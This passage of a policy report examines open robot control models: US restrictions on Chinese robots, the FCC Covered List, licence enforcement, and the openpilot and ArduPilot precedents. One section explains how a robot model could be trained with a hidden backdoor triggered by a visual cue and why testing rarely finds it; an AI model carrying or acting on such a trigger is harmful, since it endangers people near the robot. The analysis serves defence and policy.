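| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | Bars direct defence contracts with Unitree, and indirect purchases from June 2027 | In force |
| American Security Robotics Act | Would bar federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots from adversary countries | In a Senate committee since March 2026 |
| House ban on military use | Would bar the US military from using Chinese robots | Passed the House in July 2026 |
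| GUARD Act | Would restrict humanoid and four-legged robots from adversary countries | Cleared a House subcommittee in September 2026, then left out of the bills the full committee advanced |
| Covered List entry | Bars new models of foreign-made mobile robots from sale | In force since 28 July 2026, with waivers |
| Guthrie–Pallone bill | Would limit such entries to companies that foreign adversaries control | Introduced in September 2026 |

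The Pentagon list is weaker than its name suggests. It triggers no sanctions, according to Dr. Web's *Unitree auf US-Militärliste* (2026). The drone maker DJI's products remained popular with American consumers after the Pentagon listed it in 2022, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Expands List of Chinese Tech Companies it Says Assists Beijing's Military*. Xiaomi sued successfully to get off the list in 2021. A week before the Pentagon listed Unitree, NVIDIA announced plans to build a research humanoid on a Unitree body, according to Prothom Alo's *US says BYD, Baidu, Alibaba and other tech giants are aiding China*.

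Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer introduced the *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* on 26 March to ban government use of Chinese robots. They said the robots could send data to China and that someone there could control them remotely, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Push Bill to Ban Government Use of Chinese Robots* (2026). The ban would also cover contractors and federal grants, but Fox News' *US targets Chinese robots over security fears* notes that consumers and private companies could still buy the same machines.

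When John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, introduced the GUARD Act in June, he said that Chinese robots "contain backdoors that can be hijacked for espionage", according to Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026). The claim has some basis, since in 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre showed that Unitree's Go1 robot dog shipped with an undocumented remote-access service. But manufacturers also install such services for technical support, so the finding doesn't establish that Unitree intended to spy, or that every Chinese robot has a backdoor.

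Dr. Web says the Pentagon list has no direct legal effect in Europe, so German factories and laboratories may keep using their Unitree robots. It advises firms to find out what Chinese hardware they have and what data leaves their premises, particularly if they supply American customers or bid for public contracts.

### The Covered List and model weights

The broadest measure came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise most electronic devices before anyone may import or sell them in the United States. In its notice of 28 July, the FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its "Covered List" of equipment that cannot receive this authorisation. National security agencies had decided that such robots pose an unacceptable risk, and the law required the commission to follow their decision.

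The entry covers a machine that moves along the ground, can work at a distance from its operator and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) including any dock. The machine must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second and controlling software. Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds* notes that the definition includes "AI or machine-learning model weights" as part of that software.

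This wording could suggest that Washington has restricted Chinese weights, but it hasn't. The law firm Sidley explains in *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) that coverage depends entirely on where the hardware comes from. A robot escapes the list if the manufacturer builds it in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components, a share that rises to 75% in 2029. Three cases show the result:

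- A new humanoid that meets this test may run Xiaomi-Robotics-1.
- A new humanoid from a Chinese factory is barred, even if it runs π0 and nothing Chinese is in its software.
- An SO-101 arm clamped to a table falls outside the definition because it doesn't move around.

The cost test may be hard to meet. Alden, who supports the ban, concedes that American robot makers could struggle to find enough domestic parts. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says the law waives the parts requirement for commercial off-the-shelf items. Alden reads the waiver as applying only to government purchases and wants the FCC to confirm that.

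The origin of the weights may matter when a company asks the Pentagon for an exemption. Sidley reports that applicants must state the country of origin of the robot's design and onboard software. An American start-up that assembled humanoids in Mexico and ran a fine-tuned Xiaomi model on them would need an exemption to sell a new robot model, and would probably have to disclose the Chinese weights. It is unclear how the Pentagon would classify a Chinese checkpoint that an American company had trained further.

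The listing also has little effect on robots already in use. According to an FCC fact sheet, people may keep the devices they own, and shops may continue selling models the commission had already authorised. Alden notes that these models include the Unitree G1, the dominant humanoid in research. Companies and universities may import up to 4,000 units of a new model for testing, though the FCC has proposed cutting that to 40.

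Some of the pressure on the FCC now comes from supporters of restrictions on China. Neenan (2026), in *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*, reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House commerce committee, worried that an "overly broad approach" could hurt American supply chains. He and the committee's senior Democrat want to limit the ban to companies that adversaries control, which would exempt a Japanese or German robot. The FCC has also started to grant exceptions. On 22 October it issued its first such waiver for robots, which lets Intel make hardware changes to automated vehicles in its factories for a year (Legal 500, *Covered List Roundup*, 2026).

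The U.S. Commerce Department opened an investigation in September 2025 into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. Such investigations can lead to tariffs, which would apply to imported machines but not to downloaded model weights.

### Data sent home and remote access

Public debate tends to merge three worries about Chinese robots. A robot may send what its cameras see to the manufacturer. The manufacturer or a hacker may be able to control it remotely. And someone may have deliberately trained harmful behaviour into the model that chooses its movements. American officials have mainly written about data and remote control. The FCC's notice quotes the agencies' warning that attackers could "remotely commandeer" robots or use them to "surveil Americans".

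Both dangers are real for connected machines. According to Sidley, the agencies relied partly on a 2026 flaw that exposed camera feeds and floor plans from thousands of household robots. In 2025 the security firm Alias Robotics found that a Unitree G1 was sending status data to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its owner.

A weights file contains no instruction to open a network connection, so it cannot on its own send data to its developer or give the developer access to the robot. Someone who runs Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on an American robot with no internet connection therefore sends nothing to Xiaomi, and Xiaomi cannot reach the robot.

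The software that comes with the weights needs more care. Most releases include code that loads the model and connects it to the robot, and that code could contact a server. Some older checkpoint formats can also hide a program that runs when the user opens the file. The safetensors format, common on Hugging Face, was designed to prevent this by storing only the numbers and a description of their layout. A cautious user can choose that format, read the loading code and block the computer's network access.

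A Chinese model run offline can protect a user's privacy better than an American model behind an API, because it doesn't need to send images to the developer. Physical Intelligence's hosted service and Google's training platform both receive images from the customer's workplace, and the customer has to trust those companies with them.

Installing American weights on a Chinese robot such as the Unitree G1 would replace its action policy but leave its firmware, radio and update service unchanged, so any remote access built into the robot would remain. Alden argues that laws requiring data to stay in the United States would not be enough, because a manufacturer could also withhold updates or switch a robot off remotely. That argument is sound for a connected robot, but it is not a reason to restrict a weights file on a disconnected one.

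Lawmakers have partly recognised the difference. The Senate bill would let the military and law enforcement study Chinese robots that cannot exchange data with China. A proposed amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would require both that an exempted robot can no longer exchange data with the foreign company and that an official finds no other cybersecurity risk. Cutting the connection would not remove a harmful behaviour in the weights, but the official's check could catch it.

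### How far a buyer can check for hidden behaviour

A developer could train a VLA to work normally until it sees a particular cue, such as a yellow sticker on a box, and then to open the gripper or swing the arm. Engineers call this a backdoor, and it can be triggered without logging in to the robot. To study these backdoors, researchers have planted them in open robot models. There appears to be no public report of a backdoor in a model released by a Chinese company.

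Of the three worries, only this one fully applies to a weights file run offline on a robot made elsewhere. The cue reaches the robot through its own camera, so disconnecting it from the network doesn't help.

Ordinary testing is a poor way to find such a cue. If it turns up in a fraction $p$ of test runs, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in $n$ runs is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a cue appears once in 10,000 runs, a buyer would need about 30,000 runs, or 500 hours at one minute per run, to have a 95% chance of finding it. An attacker would pick a cue that never appears by accident, so no number of ordinary runs would reveal it.

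Publishing the training data would let buyers search it for strange patterns, such as a gripper that always opens near the same sticker, but Xiaomi has kept its 100,000 hours of recordings private. Even with public data, a buyer could not tell whether the developer had added other recordings. The only thorough check is to retrain the model from the published data and compare the two models, which few buyers could afford. Comparing a file's digital fingerprint with the publisher's shows that nobody altered the file in transit, but it cannot reveal what the publisher put in it.

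Fine-tuning may weaken a hidden behaviour, but a buyer who doesn't know the cue that triggers it cannot test whether it is gone. Safeguards that don't rely on the weights are more reliable. The controller's force and workspace limits apply whatever the model commands, and a closed work cell makes it harder for an outsider to put a cue in front of the camera.

These safeguards also protect against ordinary errors, which are much more likely. A backdoor that stayed within the limits could still spoil goods or put the wrong part in a machine. That risk is probably small enough for a firm packing boxes to accept, but it is a good reason for a military base or a power station to avoid weights from a company that an adversary could pressure. At such sites, the adversary might plan years ahead, and a person might carry in the cue that triggers the backdoor.

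Nationality is an imperfect guide even there. Anyone can upload a fine-tuned checkpoint with a trigger in it, and an anonymous user has less to lose by doing so than a company releasing a model under its own name. American models can also contain Chinese weights. NVIDIA built the backbone of GR00T N1.7 from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, and the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list on the same day as Unitree. NVIDIA's further training may have changed those weights a good deal, but it was not designed to find backdoors. Regulators writing a rule against "Chinese models" would have to decide whether it covers GR00T.

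### Copies already downloaded

No measure in the table above prohibits Chinese weights, and a ban by Congress would not remove the copies people already have. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has been public since August, and, as with Praxis-1, its Apache licence would let people host it elsewhere if the download page disappeared. A user could also fine-tune and rename it, and an inspector might then not recognise it.

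With thousands of copies of the weights in circulation, a ban on Chinese robot models is unlikely to stop a determined individual. Restrictions are more likely to work on the organisations American officials worry about most. Federal agencies, defence contractors and electricity companies keep records and answer to auditors, and most would delete a model if the law required it. A rule requiring them to declare the origin of their robots' weights could therefore be effective.

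A ban would also cut lawful users off from later versions, which matters in a field where Xiaomi claims to have nearly doubled the success rate of a model only 15 months old. Old copies would become much less appealing as better models appeared, but they would keep working, and so would anything hidden in them.

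## Earlier open autonomy software: openpilot and ArduPilot

Two open programs were operating heavy or dangerous machines long before anyone could download a VLA. openpilot steers, accelerates and brakes ordinary cars while the driver watches the road. ArduPilot controls drones, aeroplanes, ground vehicles and submarines. Their developers have had years to learn what they can still control after publishing their code.

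### How a regulator's letter led to free code

George Hotz, a programmer known for hacking the iPhone, founded comma.ai and planned to sell a $999 kit, the comma one, by the end of 2016. It would have added automated steering and speed control to certain Honda and Acura cars. On 27 October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, sent him a letter and a special order demanding information. Fortune's *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016) reports that NHTSA warned it could prohibit sales if it found the kit defective. Regulators had become more assertive since May, when a Tesla driver died with Autopilot switched on.

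Tatarevic (2016) reproduces the order in *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel*. NHTSA asked on which roads, at what speeds and in what weather a car with the kit could operate safely, and what testing supported the answer. It also asked what the kit would do in a car that comma.ai did not support, and whether it blocked the rear-view mirror. Hotz had until 10 November to reply or risk a fine of $21,000 a day.

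NHTSA "strongly" encouraged Hotz to delay sales until he could ensure the kit was safe, but did not order him to cancel it. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* also describes the letter as a request for proof of safety. Tatarevic thought Hotz could have answered in a day. Robohub was more sympathetic, arguing that comma.ai relied purely on machine learning and so could not answer many questions that Tesla could. A company selling a robot that runs a VLA would have the same trouble with the question about safe conditions. Putting the brick in a new position was enough to disrupt SmolVLA, and no one can list in advance every change that would have such an effect.

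Hotz cancelled the comma one the next day. On 30 November comma.ai published the code as openpilot, along with plans for building the hardware at home. Korosec (2016) wrote in *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild* that publishing the code let the company get round the regulators and improve the software quickly. Within half a day, people on comma.ai's forum were working on versions for older Teslas and the Ford Fusion. NHTSA declined to comment.

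Hotz probably had reasons besides the letter. He told Korosec that he wanted to own a network of self-driving cars, and compared the plan to Google giving away Android to keep people on its services. If 100 hobbyists built the hardware, he said, comma.ai would have the second-largest such network after Tesla, and their driving would supply data. He also hoped to take a share of what owners' cars might one day earn as taxis. He had little patience with oversight, and told Fortune (2017) that self-driving cars needed only engineers, not manufacturers or regulators.

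The episode shows how a robot company could avoid any rule that applies only to device sales. The company could publish the software and building plans instead and let users assemble the device themselves, leaving the regulator with no seller to question.

### A disclaimer and the work behind it

comma.ai publishes openpilot under the permissive MIT licence. A notice in capital letters adds that the software is of alpha quality, is for research only and "is not a product". Users must comply with local law themselves and must indemnify comma.ai against any claim that arises from their use, much as NVIDIA requires of GR00T's users.

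In December 2016, IEEE Spectrum's *Who's Liable for George Hotz's Self-Driving Software?* quoted several lawyers on who would be responsible for a crash. Most thought the user would have to pay. Michael Overly, a technology lawyer, said a licence binds only the person who accepts it, so an injured pedestrian could still sue the developer for negligence. Heather Meeker, a software licensing specialist, said nobody can disclaim product liability for personal injury, though she expected those rules to cover actual products and not code. The law on software has changed since then.

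A company can disclaim responsibility and still do careful safety work. On its *Safety* page, comma.ai offers no warranty of fitness for any purpose, but the page also describes how the company analyses hazards, follows car-industry safety standards and tests each release in simulation, on hardware and in a vehicle. The openpi README includes a disclaimer but doesn't describe any such safety work.

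### Limits on a separate circuit board

openpilot's driving model is a neural network, and comma.ai does not rely on it for the basic protections. The model's commands reach the car through the panda, a small board with its own processor that connects to the car's internal network. Firmware on the panda checks each command and blocks those that break its rules:

- When the board is switched on, it sends nothing until the software selects a safety mode, according to opendbc, the repository that holds the firmware.
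- It passes on control commands only after the driver has turned on cruise control.
- It stops passing them on as soon as the driver brakes or cancels.
- It limits how hard the software can steer, so that the strongest command allowed needs 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways.

A typical American motorway lane is about 3.7 metres wide and a car about 1.8 metres, which leaves just under a metre on each side. If the model failed in the worst possible way, a car in the middle of its lane would reach the line in about 0.9 seconds, after travelling some 27 metres at 110 kilometres an hour. An alert driver might just have time to correct it, but a driver looking at a phone would not.

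The steering limit therefore depends on another safeguard, a camera inside the car that monitors the driver. If the driver seems distracted, openpilot gives an alert. comma.ai calls an alert driver "necessary, but not sufficient".

In the blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the company explains that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network. It invites people to change the model, interface and tuning, provided they leave the panda code and driver monitoring alone. This separation, also found in robots with a force-limiting controller, lets outsiders experiment with the learned part without removing the protection.

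The panda can only block commands, so it cannot supply one that the model failed to give. For example, openpilot may not notice a stationary car, a cyclist or an animal in the road, and the driver then has to brake. A force cap on a robot arm has the same limitation, because it does nothing if the robot fails to move a hot pan away from a child.

### Modified versions that weaken the safeguards

Anyone can publish an altered copy of openpilot, known as a fork. comma.ai forbids forks that disable or weaken driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering and braking. A fork that changes the safety code may not use the openpilot name and must still pass the full set of safety tests. If a fork breaks these rules, the company bans both its developer and its users from comma.ai's servers.

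Some developers cooperate with comma.ai. sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications* commits the project's official versions to comma.ai's policy and lists changes the project will not accept, such as letting the software keep controlling the car's speed after the driver presses the brake.

The developer of another fork, Apilot, tells users that comma.ai has listed it as unsafe, probably because of changes to driver monitoring. The developer's notes add that the panda code is also modified, so comma.ai will ban any device that connects to its online service. The notes say that users are responsible for any accidents and should install the official version if they have doubts. Apilot remains available, however, and a banned device can presumably still drive the car. Users can also compile their own panda firmware and turn on modes that comma.ai disables in its releases.

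So the bans discourage people from using dangerous forks but don't prevent it. They work only because comma.ai runs servers that many owners want to use. Physical Intelligence has no such leverage over people who run π0 on their own computers. It could copy comma.ai's rule on names, since Apache 2.0 gives users no right to the developer's trademarks, but it would first have to write safety tests for modified versions of π0.

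### The missing crash record

There appears to be no public report of an openpilot recall or of a crash that investigators blamed on the software. This is only weak evidence that openpilot is safe, because crashes involving it could easily go unrecorded.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) treats driver-assistance software as vehicle equipment and requires companies to report certain crashes that happen while such a system is on or just after it turns off. Companies must report crashes that meet specified criteria within one day of learning of them. But the order applies only to companies that NHTSA has named, and they can report only the crashes they hear about. The anonymous author of a fork is unlikely to be named, and a police officer at the scene may not realise that an ordinary Honda was running software its owner had installed. In 2026 NHTSA sought to reinstate its approval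 for collecting the reports.

A recall would also be difficult, because comma.ai can correct its official version but cannot correct the forks or reach devices that never connect to its servers. The record is even poorer for robot arms, because the order covers only road vehicles.

### ArduPilot's licence and its rule against weapons

Chris Anderson, a former editor of the magazine *Wired*, started ArduPilot in his basement in 2007 as a hobby project. Volunteers and paid developers in many countries now maintain it and publish it under version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3), which lets anyone run, change and sell the software for any purpose. Anyone who distributes a modified version must give the recipients its source code on the same terms, but an army that keeps its version internal does not have to publish the code.

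The GPL also prevents distributors from adding their own restrictions. A ban on weapons would therefore need a new licence and, in practice, the agreement of the many contributors who own parts of the code.

The project has instead made rules for its own members. Under ArduPilot's (2018) code of conduct, developers pledge "not [to] knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization" of systems that use the software. They may not design, test or use such weapons, even outside the project. They also may not knowingly help with projects where ArduPilot would be in control of human lives, such as crewed aircraft. The project can reject code and ban contributors, but the code of conduct does not bind someone who only downloads the software.

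A member of the development team acknowledged in the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?* that the team could do little except refuse to support or advertise military uses, and that people had already used ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts. Another participant was uneasy about ArduPilot's ability to drop bags of flour or fruit on a target, since the calculation of when to release them is the same for a bomb. Removing the feature would take a game away from hobbyists, but an army could replace it with perhaps a few days of programming.

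Hardware makers can do a little more because they can refuse orders. Holybro's *Code of Conduct* rules out selling its autopilot equipment for weapons or military drones, and the company has introduced compliance measures for its ban on sales to countries under embargo. Buyers can still lie or go through a middleman.

### The attack of June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with small drones it had smuggled into Russia. According to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), the service targeted five bases and hit aircraft at four, and the strike on the fifth failed when munitions exploded on the way there.

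It's FOSS's *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia* reports that the attack used over 100 drones, hidden in shipping containers on lorries, and concludes from the published videos that the operators used ArduPilot for navigation. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* also identifies the software as ArduPilot. Ukrainian reports gave 41 aircraft destroyed or damaged, while Hamill (2025), in *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare*, cites an American estimate of about 20 hit, 10 of them destroyed.

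Anderson commented on the footage, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy." Jason Short, another ArduPilot co-creator, wrote that he would never have predicted it and had "just wanted to make flying robots". In the reported comments, neither man condemned the attack or called for new restrictions.

Hamill also interviewed Amanda Brock, the head of OpenUK, which promotes open technology. She said that open-source licences do not restrict who uses software or why, and that Russia could use ArduPilot just as Ukraine had. She compared banning open source after the attack to banning knives after a stabbing. The comparison is fair for a general-purpose autopilot, though governments do restrict the sale of some knives, and a free download has no seller to regulate.

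ArduPilot's policy has hardly changed since. In December 2025 its code of conduct was still the 2018 version, and as of May 2026 its *Global Announcements* included no statement about the attack. In 2026 the project had rules for AI coding assistants that forbid them to generate code that supports weaponisation. These rules extend the old pledge to a new kind of contributor but, like the pledge, have no effect on users.

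PX4, the other major open autopilot, has a permissive licence, so companies can build closed products on it. PX4 and ArduPilot both belonged to Dronecode, a Linux Foundation project, until ArduPilot left in 2016. In slides from 2026, Dronecode presents "battlefield tested drone swarms" as an achievement. Lorenz Meier, who created PX4, co-founded Auterion, which is fitting about 50,000 Ukrainian attack drones with autonomous guidance under a German-funded $100 million contract. According to *La société américaine Auterion va équiper 50 000 drones Shrike ukrainiens*, the operator picks a target up to 800 metres away and the drone then follows it by camera, even if it loses its radio link. The kit runs Auterion's own operating system, so the contract is better evidence of Meier's willingness to do military work than of how armies use the free PX4 software.

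Armies have used open autopilots whether or not the developers approved. A use restriction in a robot model's licence, such as the rule in Google's Gemma terms against dangerous activities, would probably not deter a state at war either.

### Where the comparison with VLAs fails

| | openpilot | ArduPilot | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine it controls | Supported car models | Drones, aircraft, ground vehicles, submarines | Whatever robot the user adapts it to |
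| What chooses the movement | A neural network and written code | Written code that follows a pilot or a planned route | A neural network |
| What the developer can do about a harmful copy | Ban it from servers and withhold the name | Refuse help and ban contributors | Nothing the company has announced |

ArduPilot is useful to an army because it follows its operator's commands, which today's VLAs often fail to do. A robot arm that fails a quarter of the time is a poor weapon, though it can still hurt someone nearby. For now, openpilot is the closer parallel because its main danger is also accidents during ordinary use. ArduPilot's history will matter more if open robot models become as dependable as an autopilot.

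openpilot's approach doesn't transfer completely either. comma.ai can treat doing nothing as always safe because a driver is sitting at the wheel. A humanoid that stops sending commands to its legs may fall on someone. An arm that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil over a worktop has not made anyone safe. Robots need a planned way to stop, which depends on their body and on what they are carrying.

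comma.ai also knows the machine. Its firmware has rules for each brand of car, and it sends the commands that carmakers designed for driver assistance, which usually have limits built in. Physical Intelligence cannot write such rules for a robot it has never seen. But many people use the same few robots, and a developer could supply limits for those. LeRobot's limit on how far each motor turns per command is a start, but it runs on the same computer as the model. A fixed cap on a separate board, as on the panda, would keep working when the user installed a different model.

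A safety limit would be harder to choose for a robot arm than for a car. Limiting a car to one metre of sideways movement in 0.9 seconds covers most of what a bad steering command can do, but the right limit for an arm would change with the tool it was holding.

Another difference is that people can read much of the older software. An engineer can read the panda's firmware line by line and test every rule in it. ArduPilot's maintainers can see what a proposed change does and refuse one that aims a weapon. This did not prevent ArduPilot's use in the war, but it let the maintainers keep weapon-aiming code out of the project itself.

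Even that is difficult with VLA weights. Suppose two people upload fine-tuned versions of π0, one trained to fold towels and the other to strike anyone who comes near. A reviewer could not tell which was which by reading the several billion numbers in each file. The hosting site would need the training recordings or a robot to test each version on.

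## What the licences forbid and whether the terms can be enforced

Reading a weights file does not reveal what someone trained it to do, so a developer who publishes one has to prohibit harmful uses in the licence.

| Model | Who can get the weights | Licence | Uses forbidden | Safety caveat | What the developer can do after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (openpi) | Anyone | Apache 2.0, plus Google's Gemma terms | Illegal, dangerous or malicious activities, and others on Google's list | May not work on other robots; nothing about injury | Google can end the agreement and demand deletion |
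| GR00T N1 | Anyone | "NVIDIA License" | Commercial deployment | Not for uses that need functional safety | Demand that the use stop, or sue |
| GR00T N1.7 | Anyone | NVIDIA Open Model License on the model card, Apache 2.0 elsewhere | Under NVIDIA's licence, unlawful uses and removing a guardrail without a substitute | Users must test the system and add guardrails | Treat the licence as ended and ask a court to stop the use |
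| SmolVLA | Anyone | Apache 2.0 | None | None about injury | Sue if someone strips the notices |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Anyone | Apache | None | None on the project page | Sue if someone strips the notices |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device | Trusted testers | Private agreement | Agreement not public; a related model card rules out safety-critical work | Add a reasoning model and a safety controller | Refuse further training and downloads, demand deletion |

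For the five models that anyone can download, the developer first has to find the offender and will then usually need a court.

### Open-source licences and behavioural clauses

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not accept licences that bar people from using software in a particular field. SmolVLA's Apache 2.0 licence meets the definition, so a missile manufacturer can use the model on the same terms as a hospital. If Hugging Face added a ban on use in missiles, the licence would no longer meet the definition.

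Some AI developers wanted more control than the usual open-source terms gave them. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, describe the Responsible AI License, which adds behavioural clauses to those terms, forbidding conduct such as surveillance or spreading misinformation. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, sorted about 605,000 Hugging Face models by licence and found that 63% had a permissive licence and 19% had one written specially for machine learning, a type that often restricts use.

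Robot models mostly inherit behavioural clauses from the licences of their backbone models. π0 and π0.5 come under Google's Gemma terms, and OpenVLA comes under Meta's Llama 2 terms. GR00T N1.7's clauses were written by its own developer, in NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI*, and apply only if the model card names the correct licence. SmolVLA, Praxis-1 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 have no behavioural clauses.

NVIDIA's list of prohibited uses adds little to the law. It bans any unlawful use, such as illegal surveillance, biometric data collection, harassment or threats. Using a humanoid robot to chase someone would probably count as harassment or a threat. NVIDIA only "encourages" users to take reasonable measures against harm, so a warehouse operator that ran the model carelessly but lawfully would not breach this clause. The clause does give NVIDIA its own grounds to act against an unlawful user, even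 if the police do nothing.

### Weapons and the 2022 pledge

The published terms for π0, GR00T N1.7, SmolVLA and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 do not mention weapons. An arms maker with a lawful government contract could use N1.7 if it also obeyed export law. N1's research-only terms would stop the same company from selling a product, as they would any other company.

OpenVLA is built on Llama 2, and Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 2 prohibits military uses, weapons development and the operation of heavy machinery. Meta wrote the policy for a language model and presumably had written advice in mind. Read literally, the rule on machinery could forbid using OpenVLA to control a large industrial arm, even though OpenVLA was designed to control robot arms.

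NVIDIA's general terms for access to its technology also bar military, medical and other uses in which a failure could injure someone, unless a product agreement allows them. This restriction does not appear to apply to GR00T, though NVIDIA could have put a similar clause in the licence for a robot model.

Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree made a broader promise in an open letter in October 2022, which Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) reproduces in full. They pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose mobile robots "or the software we develop that enables advanced robotics", and not to help anyone else do so. They also promised to review customers' plans when possible and to explore technical features that would reduce the risk of weaponisation. The companies did not object to "existing technologies"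 that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

The signatories were reacting to people who had publicised videos of home-made armed robots. The Robot Report noted that some of the robots in those videos were the signatories' own products. The letter did not stop other companies from arming robots. Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) added an update on 1 December about a Chinese company's robot dog that carried a machine gun on its back and could be dropped from a drone.

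There appears to be no public report of a signatory arming a robot itself. The Pentagon lists Unitree as a Chinese military company, but that does not show that Unitree broke the pledge. The letter sets up no monitor, so outsiders would have trouble proving a breach, and it includes no penalty for one. Its signatories conceded that their commitment alone was not enough and asked policymakers to prohibit misuse.

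The promise to review customers is also hard to apply to open weights. Unitree can ask who is buying a robot dog, but it cannot ask who is downloading its open UnifoLM models unless it gates access to them. The developers of the models in the table did not sign the letter. NVIDIA lists two signatories, Agility and ANYbotics, among the companies adopting parts of its GR00T platform. The pledge restricts these two companies more on weapons than the N1.7 licence does.

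### Whether copyright protects weights

If someone breaks the terms, the developer's legal options depend partly on whether copyright protects the weights. A contract binds only people who accepted it, while copyright applies to anyone who copies a protected work without permission. In 2008, a US appeals court held in Jacobsen v. Katzer that violating an open-source licence's conditions can infringe copyright. That reasoning would protect the code in openpi, but no court appears to have decided whether it extends to a weights file.

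The argument against copyright protection for weights is that copyright covers original expression by a person, whereas an optimisation procedure, not an engineer, set the 3 billion weights in GR00T N1.7. The cost of training does not make them eligible, since US courts do not grant copyright as a reward for effort.

The case against copyright protection for weights seems somewhat stronger than the case for it. A developer could argue that NVIDIA's engineers chose the recordings and designed the network, just as a photographer makes choices that earn protection even though the camera works automatically. But nobody can point to the engineers' choices in a list of numbers, as they can to a photographer's choices in a picture. European law also protects some databases that were expensive to assemble, though it is unclear whether a weights file counts as a database.

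NVIDIA states in its licence that it owns the model, but that claim does not create a copyright. Google could also use trade-secret law, which protects valuable information that its owner keeps confidential, for Gemini Robotics On-Device. It could pursue a tester who leaked the checkpoint, and perhaps anyone who knowingly took it from that tester. A developer gives up this protection when it publishes the weights.

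### Whether downloading counts as agreeing

If copyright doesn't protect the weights, a developer who wants to enforce a licence has to show that the user accepted it as a contract. NVIDIA makes people tick a box before they download GR00T's backbone, and US courts usually enforce terms that a user had to click to accept. GR00T N1.7 itself has no such box, and its licence treats any use of the model as acceptance.

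Courts are more sceptical of that approach. In Specht v. Netscape (2002), an appeals court refused to hold people to the terms of a free program because the terms appeared further down the page than the download button. An engineer who installs N1.7 from GitHub is in a similar position, since the software fetches the weights automatically on first use. A firm would find it harder to claim it didn't know the terms if its staff had read the model card.

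NVIDIA has also weakened its position by naming two licences for N1.7. A user accused of breaking the stricter one could argue that NVIDIA had offered the model on looser terms, and courts often interpret an unclear contract against the company that wrote it.

Licence wording also changes between versions. The April 2025 version of NVIDIA's licence ended a user's rights if they weakened any guardrail. By October, NVIDIA had added an exception for users who install a similar one. To enforce the terms, a developer would have to show which version the user had accepted.

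A licensor that wins in court may not gain much. NVIDIA requires most disputes to go to courts in Santa Clara County, California, but it can seek an urgent order in any country. Damages would be hard to calculate because the company gave the model away and lost no sale. A court order to stop the breach would be more useful, at least against a firm that had built a product on the model.

### Finding a breach on an offline robot

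The developer also has to learn of the breach. A robot that runs π0 without a network connection sends nothing to Physical Intelligence or Google, so they would have to hear of it from an employee, a competitor, a journalist or someone else. ArduPilot's founder recognised his software in published footage of the Ukrainian attack. It is fairly easy to catch a company selling robots to the public, since a developer can buy one and examine it, but not somebody using a robot arm in a garage.

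A developer with a copy of the suspect file could probably prove where it came from. NVIDIA's fine-tuning tutorial for GR00T N1.7 keeps the language part of the model frozen and trains only the rest, so the frozen part of a checkpoint made that way would match the original exactly. Some users also compress the weights to fit a smaller graphics card, as the third-party package *rskill gr00t n17 libero* describes. Compression rounds the weights, but a close match would still be hard to explain as coincidence.

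The difficulty is getting the file. A court can order a company to hand it over during a lawsuit, but the developer needs some evidence before it can sue.

### How terms disappear in copies

Suppose an engineer fine-tunes π0 and uploads the result labelled "Apache 2.0", with no mention of Google's terms. The engineer has broken the duty to pass those terms on, but Google would struggle to show that the next user accepted them. If copyright covers the weights, the next user may be infringing without knowing it; otherwise, Google probably has no claim against that user.

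Jewitt, Li and colleagues measured how often software projects violate model licences. They collected the licence labels of 1.6 million models on Hugging Face up to April 2025. For the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes, they searched GitHub for Python code that named the model and checked that the code loaded it. Among 362,424 links between a model and a software project, they judged that 128,568, or 35.5%, violated the model's licence. Projects complied with machine-learning licences, the group with most of the behavioural clauses, in 0.4% of cases. They complied with non-commercial licences, like the one on GR00T N1, in 6.7% of cases.

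The 35.5% depends heavily on the definition of a violation. Jewitt and colleagues applied two other sets of compatibility rules to the same links and got 1.1% and 3.2%. Those rules take little account of the special terms in machine-learning licences, so they probably miss real breaches. But many of the projects may contain only a line of code that fetches the model from its original page, where the terms are still visible, and a project can put its own code under Apache 2.0 without relicensing the model. So the study is better evidence that developers rarely repeat a model's terms than that a third of them break the law.

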